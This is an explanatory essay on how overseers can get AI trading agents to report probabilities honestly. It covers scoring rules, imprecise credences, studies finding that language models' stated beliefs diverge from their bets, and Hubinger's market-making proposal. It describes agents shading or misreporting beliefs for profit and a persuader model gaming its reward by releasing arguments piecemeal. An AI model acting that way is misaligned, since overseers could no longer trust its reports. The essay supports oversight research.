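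An agent without rivals may add a larger markup when its customers are uninformed. In Milionis and colleagues' example, when uninformed customers replace moderately informed ones, the larger markup offsets half of the fall in the break-even spread. The test works better if a rival is already keeping the markup down.

The agent also needs a good reason to believe that its customers are uninformed. The overseer could use automated customers that use a public random number generator to choose whether to buy or sell, and let the agent inspect their code. These customers should still refuse bad prices as often as ordinary customers do, or the agent could charge them almost anything. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so the overseer should repeat each condition many times.

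Suppose an agent normally quotes 0.50 and 0.692, but quotes 0.551 and 0.647 to customers it knows are uninformed. The square root of R falls from 1.5 to about 1.22. If the other causes of the spread affect the odds by the same factor in both cases, protection from informed customers accounts for a factor of 1.5/1.22, or about 1.23. Substituting 1.23 for √R in the formula gives an assumed informed share of about 10%, half of what the original quotes seemed to imply. The overseer can compare this share with the one estimated from payout rates. If that estimate is 20%, the agent is underestimating how much its customers know, even though its total spread is wide enough to cover the losses.

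## Can an overseer get an agent to report its uncertainty honestly?

An overseer who can't tell how an agent set its prices could ask the agent for its probability. The answer is useful only if the agent has a reason to be truthful, and an agent that states its probability as a public price often has a reason to shade it.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*. An agent must name one price for a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, and an expert who already knows the outcome then chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. Suppose the agent's belief is 0.6. If it names 60 cents, it loses 40 cents if the event happens and 60 cents if it doesn't, or 48 cents on average. If it names $1, it loses nothing if the event happens and $1 if it doesn't, or 40 cents on average. The agent should name $1 for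 any belief above 0.5 and $0 for any belief below it, so the overseer learns only which side of 0.5 the belief is on. If the agent can name separate buying and selling prices, it will offer to buy at $0 and sell at $1, and the overseer learns nothing.

### Paying for accuracy

A proper scoring rule removes the expert. Suppose the overseer pays the agent $100 minus a penalty. For a report of r, the quadratic rule sets the penalty at $100 × (1−r)² if the event happens and $100 × r² if it doesn't. An agent with a belief of 0.6 therefore expects a penalty of $100 times:

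0.6(1−r)² + 0.4r² = 0.24 + (r − 0.6)²

The agent can't change the 0.24, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other term is zero only if the agent reports 0.6.

| Report | Pay if the event happens | Pay if it doesn't | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| 0.6 | $84 | $64 | $76 |
| 0.7 | $91 | $51 | $75 |
| 0.9 | $99 | $19 | $67 |
| 1.0 | $100 | $0 | $60 |

The rule is equivalent to a set of trades that nobody can choose among. For example, 100 tickets that each pay $1 if the event happens are priced at 0.5 cents, 1.5 cents and so on up to 99.5 cents, and the agent must buy every ticket priced below its report. If the agent believes the probability is 0.6 and reports that, it buys 60 tickets at an average of 30 cents and expects to gain $18. If it reports 0.7, it also buys ten tickets that cost an average of 65 cents but are worth 60 cents each to it, so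 its expected gain falls by 50 cents. If it reports 0.5, it misses ten tickets that cost an average of 55 cents, and its expected gain falls by the same amount. Apart from a fixed payment and the size of the stakes, this is the quadratic rule. By a theorem that Schervish and colleagues restate, every proper scoring rule is equivalent to a price list like this, though the number of tickets at each price may vary.

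The quadratic rule penalizes small lies only lightly. In the example, overstating a belief by ten percentage points costs the agent $1. But if buyers can read the report, and the lie raises the price of the 500 tickets the agent wants to sell by one cent each, the agent makes $5. The overseer should therefore keep the report private until the agent has finished trading, or use larger stakes.

Schervish and colleagues mention that the currency of its reward may also affect which forecast an agent prefers. Suppose an agent forecasts whether a drug will be approved and is paid in shares that will be worth twice as much if it is. If the agent believes the probability of approval is 0.6, it does best to report 0.75.

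### Why no score works for every range

Suppose the agent's belief is a credal set running from 0.5 to 0.7. The overseer could ask for both ends and charge the average of their two penalties, which is $17 if the event happens and $37 if it doesn't. But a report of exactly 0.6 costs $16 or $36, so the agent saves $1 either way by hiding its vagueness. The overseer could instead charge the smaller of the two penalties, but then the agent would report a range of 0 to 1 and never pay anything.

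No other formula solves the problem. Honestly reporting a credal set is clearly best only if, under every probability in the set, the honest report's expected score is at least as high as any other report's. For an agent that knows nothing, the set includes both 0 and 1, so a report of "0 to 1" must score at least as well as every other report whether or not the event happens. But then an agent whose belief is exactly 0.6 has no reason to say so unless that report scores just as well. The only rule that never tempts any agent to lie therefore gives every report the same score, which leaves no agent with a reason to be honest.

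Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove this version of the result in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) had already shown in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that no real-valued scoring rule is strictly proper for agents that report a lower and an upper probability.

Philosophers care about this result because it bears on whether vague beliefs can be rational. Jim Joyce held that rational beliefs aim at accuracy and that a set of probabilities represents some beliefs better than a single number. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, argue that he can't keep both views as they stand. They would drop the requirement that a rational person expect their own belief to be strictly more accurate than every alternative. Miriam Schoenfield reached a similar impossibility result.

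Jason Konek has developed scores that allow for vague beliefs. They weigh the error of accepting bets that turn out badly against the error of failing to accept bets that would have turned out well. An agent with a wide range of probabilities accepts fewer bad bets but also misses more good ones. If the overseer penalises bad bets more heavily, an agent with vague beliefs may no longer gain by naming a single number.

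However, an agent with an exact belief may then gain by reporting a range. In a simple version with one ticket, suppose the overseer applies the quadratic penalty to both kinds of error and gives bad bets 60% of the weight. An agent with a belief of exactly 0.6 does best by reporting a range of 0.50 to 0.692. These endpoints are also its break-even quotes when 20% of customers know the outcome, because the heavier penalty for bad bets affects the agent in the same way as informed customers. Konek aims to show that for each coherent vague belief, some reasonable score permits it. An overseer's task is harder because it must choose the score before it knows the belief.

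### Two ways to learn the range

Schervish and colleagues suggest that the overseer instead announce a proper scoring rule for single numbers and ask the agent which reports it would consider acceptable. If the agent accepts exactly the reports that are best according to at least one probability in its set, its answer is that set. But the overseer scores only one number, so the agent has no financial reason to list the others truthfully.

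The method also fails for an agent that uses worst-case reasoning, because such an agent finds only one report acceptable. Under the quadratic rule, that report is the number in its range closest to 0.5. Agents with ranges of 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.9 therefore both report 0.5. Under another proper rule that Schervish and colleagues describe, both would report 0.577.

In Singh and colleagues' scheme, the overseer tells the agent how it will turn a reported range of probabilities into a decision, and pays the agent a share of what the decision earns. If the overseer always uses the midpoint, the agent has no incentive to report its true range, because 0.5 to 0.7, 0.4 to 0.8 and exactly 0.6 all lead to the same decision and the same pay. The overseer must therefore choose at random, after the agent reports, how much weight to give each end of the range.

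In a simplified version that uses the quadratic rule, the overseer tosses a coin and scores the lower end of the reported range on heads and the upper end on tails. The agent likewise calculates its expected penalty using the lower end of its true range on heads and the upper end on tails. With a range of 0.5 to 0.7, an honest agent expects a penalty of $25 on heads and $21 on tails, or $23 on average. If it reports exactly 0.6 instead, it expects $26 and $22, or $24 on average.

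The method works only if the agent lets the coin flip determine which end of its range counts. An agent that always treats its range as 0.6 expects to pay $25 for the honest report and $24 for reporting 0.6, so it reports 0.6 instead of the range. The overseer must also sometimes base a real decision on a weighting it wouldn't have chosen. And the decision has to be sensitive enough for different beliefs to lead to different actions, which rules out a simple choice between signing a contract and refusing it.

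### Leamer's proposal for scientific papers

Bids and asks could still be useful reports if the people quoting them had to trade at those prices. In *Bid-Ask Spreads for Subjective Probabilities*, Leamer (1986) suggested that researchers publish prices for tickets on "interesting and decidable events" related to their work. A journal would automatically print any higher bid or lower ask, along with an article on the method if it was interesting enough. Subscribers could trade with the researcher at the published prices, and the journal would hold the stakes. Researchers could withdraw a price at any time, which would protect them from the main danger of making a firm offer.

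Leamer thought that authors would resist naming a single price at which they would both buy and sell, because that is unfair to whoever sets the price. With separate buying and selling prices, they could avoid taking a position where they had no opinion. Readers could measure progress in a field by how far its spreads narrowed and its prices moved towards $0 or $1.

He started by quoting his own prices on whether a journal in the 1980 *Social Science Citation Index* would adopt his scheme by 1990. He would sell a $1 ticket for two cents or buy one for a thousandth of a cent.

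Leamer called the scheme "half-baked" and expected strategy to affect the prices. For example, if the lowest published ask is 40 cents, an author who would break even at 25 may offer 39. He also worried that the wealthy would set the prices instead of the well informed, though he thought this would correct itself as money passed from those who were wrong to those who were right. A journal could instead give each subscriber 1,000 units of an invented currency called "smarts" and award a free subscription to whoever had the most at the end of the year.

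### Whose money is at stake?

Leamer's authors would lose their own money on a bad quote, but when an AI agent honours a bad quote, its owner usually pays. A scoring rule has the same weakness, because a promised payment can't motivate an agent that doesn't care about it. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) do not assume that language models want money or any other particular reward. They add that it is hard to make a reward in a simulation credible to a model.

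They did test whether mentioning a score changes a model's answers. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a particular condition, with and without saying that they would judge the answer by its squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the two answers differed about as much as repeated answers to the same question, while Llama-4 Scout's answers differed much more. The stable answers might mean that the stronger models were already reporting honestly, or that the announced score gave them no incentive.

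A developer can avoid the credibility problem by using the scoring rule as the reward during training. The rule then shapes the model's reports whether or not an offer of money would. But if the same training also rewards trading profits and lets counterparties see the reports, the model may still learn to distort them.

### What models say and how they bet

An overseer can also compare an agent's stated probability with its actions. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how confident they were about questions on Metaculus. They then showed each model the market odds and asked it to bet up to $100 in line with its beliefs. No model chose the side implied by its stated confidence more than 79% of the time in any condition, and several strong models often chose the other side.

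Most of the models bet correctly on a fair coin, so they could do the basic calculation. Seeing the odds may have led them to revise their estimates on the real questions, but that would not normally reverse a bet. A model that gives a 70% probability and then sees a price of 40 cents might lower its estimate to 50%, but it should still buy. Pal and colleagues also found that well-calibrated models weren't reliably more consistent, so a good forecasting record doesn't show that an agent will act on its forecasts.

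Newer models do better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases, 500 each on kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They checked whether one hidden number per case, treated as the model's belief, could explain all 16 answers. For the strongest models it explained them well, and a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

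Some of the questions presented the same choice in different ways. A model might be asked to act if the probability was above one third, or to accept a bet that gained two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was presented as a bet. An overseer who took such a model's bid as its probability would therefore underestimate it. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could justify this behaviour. This behaviour was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models for which they show these results.

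A model's belief can also change while it reasons. When Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning they wrote. An overseer who wants to know the belief behind a particular trade should therefore ask an agent that has the same reasoning in its context, preferably in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't influence the trade.

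Yamin and colleagues looked for information that models used but didn't report. If a model's stated probability reflects all the information it has about a patient, its decision whether to diagnose a condition shouldn't improve predictions of whether the patient has it. Their statistical test found extra information in the decisions for all 16 combinations of model and medical task. Adding the decision reduced prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama-4 Scout and by 5% to 6% for the other models, though for some of these the gain could have been due to chance. Passing such a test wouldn't prove honesty, because a sophisticated agent could misreport its belief and choose actions to match.

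An overseer who can see a model's token probabilities, the chances it gives each possible next piece of text, can also see how close the model came to a different decision. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2026) prove that under ordinary sampling these probabilities on average equal how often the model would make each choice. In their experiment on shopping decisions, using them cut the computation needed for an accurate estimate by a factor of up to 20. An overseer could raise the price of a ticket one cent at a time and find where the agent becomes more likely to refuse than to buy.

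### Predicting what a person will come to believe

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes training one model, the predictor, to estimate what a person will eventually think about a question, instead of asking the model for its own belief. A second model, the persuader, looks for an argument that will move the person as far as possible from that estimate. The two models take turns until the estimate stops changing. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the persuader.

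Suppose a predictor estimates that a person will end up 60% confident that a contract is safe to sign. The persuader then points out a clause that would lower her confidence to 30%. In market terms, the predictor has quoted 60 cents with no spread, and the persuader has sold a ticket at that price before making it worth 30 cents. A dealer would want to prevent this trade, but in training the predictor learns from it to allow for the argument in advance. Ideally, the predictor's final estimate is what she would believe after hearing every relevant argument.

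The persuader must care only about its next argument. Otherwise it might release information in small pieces and collect a reward for each one. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which applies market making to groups of language models, says its framework allows for agents that can't see earlier information, as a way to prevent long-term manipulation.

A commenter on Hubinger's post doubted that training would settle on the truth even so. In the commenter's example, the question is how many of a large number of coins landed heads, and the person sees only the coins the persuader reveals. If the predictor gives the right answer immediately, the persuader earns nothing. If the persuader reveals one random coin at a time, each coin moves the person's estimate by half a head and earns a reward. Hubinger replied that a persuader that reasons about how its own strategy affects the predictor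 isn't short-sighted in the sense he intends. The commenter then asked how anyone could train a persuader that is short-sighted in that sense.

Commenters also compared the proposal with AI safety via debate, in which two models argue before a human judge. A debate judge only has to decide which argument is better, whereas the person in Hubinger's proposal has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,000 numbers and the person can add only two at a time. Debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single addition in about ten steps, but the persuader might need about 1,000. Hubinger answered that the persuader could cite the predictor's own answers for smaller sums. A commenter objected that this could make arguments circular, with the predictor's wrong answers to 2 + 5 and 8 − 5 each used to support the other.

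Some questions may take too long to settle. One commenter asked how the predictor would handle a question as hard as "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" would have been for someone in 1690. If training stops after a fixed number of arguments, the predictor may learn to report whatever the person thinks at that point.

The predictor's report may also differ from its belief. If a false argument would convince the person, an accurate predictor has to forecast that she will believe it. Hubinger hopes to expose lies by letting the persuader question and inspect earlier versions of itself. He concedes that some bad arguments may be more convincing than any good one, even after the person has heard every counterargument.
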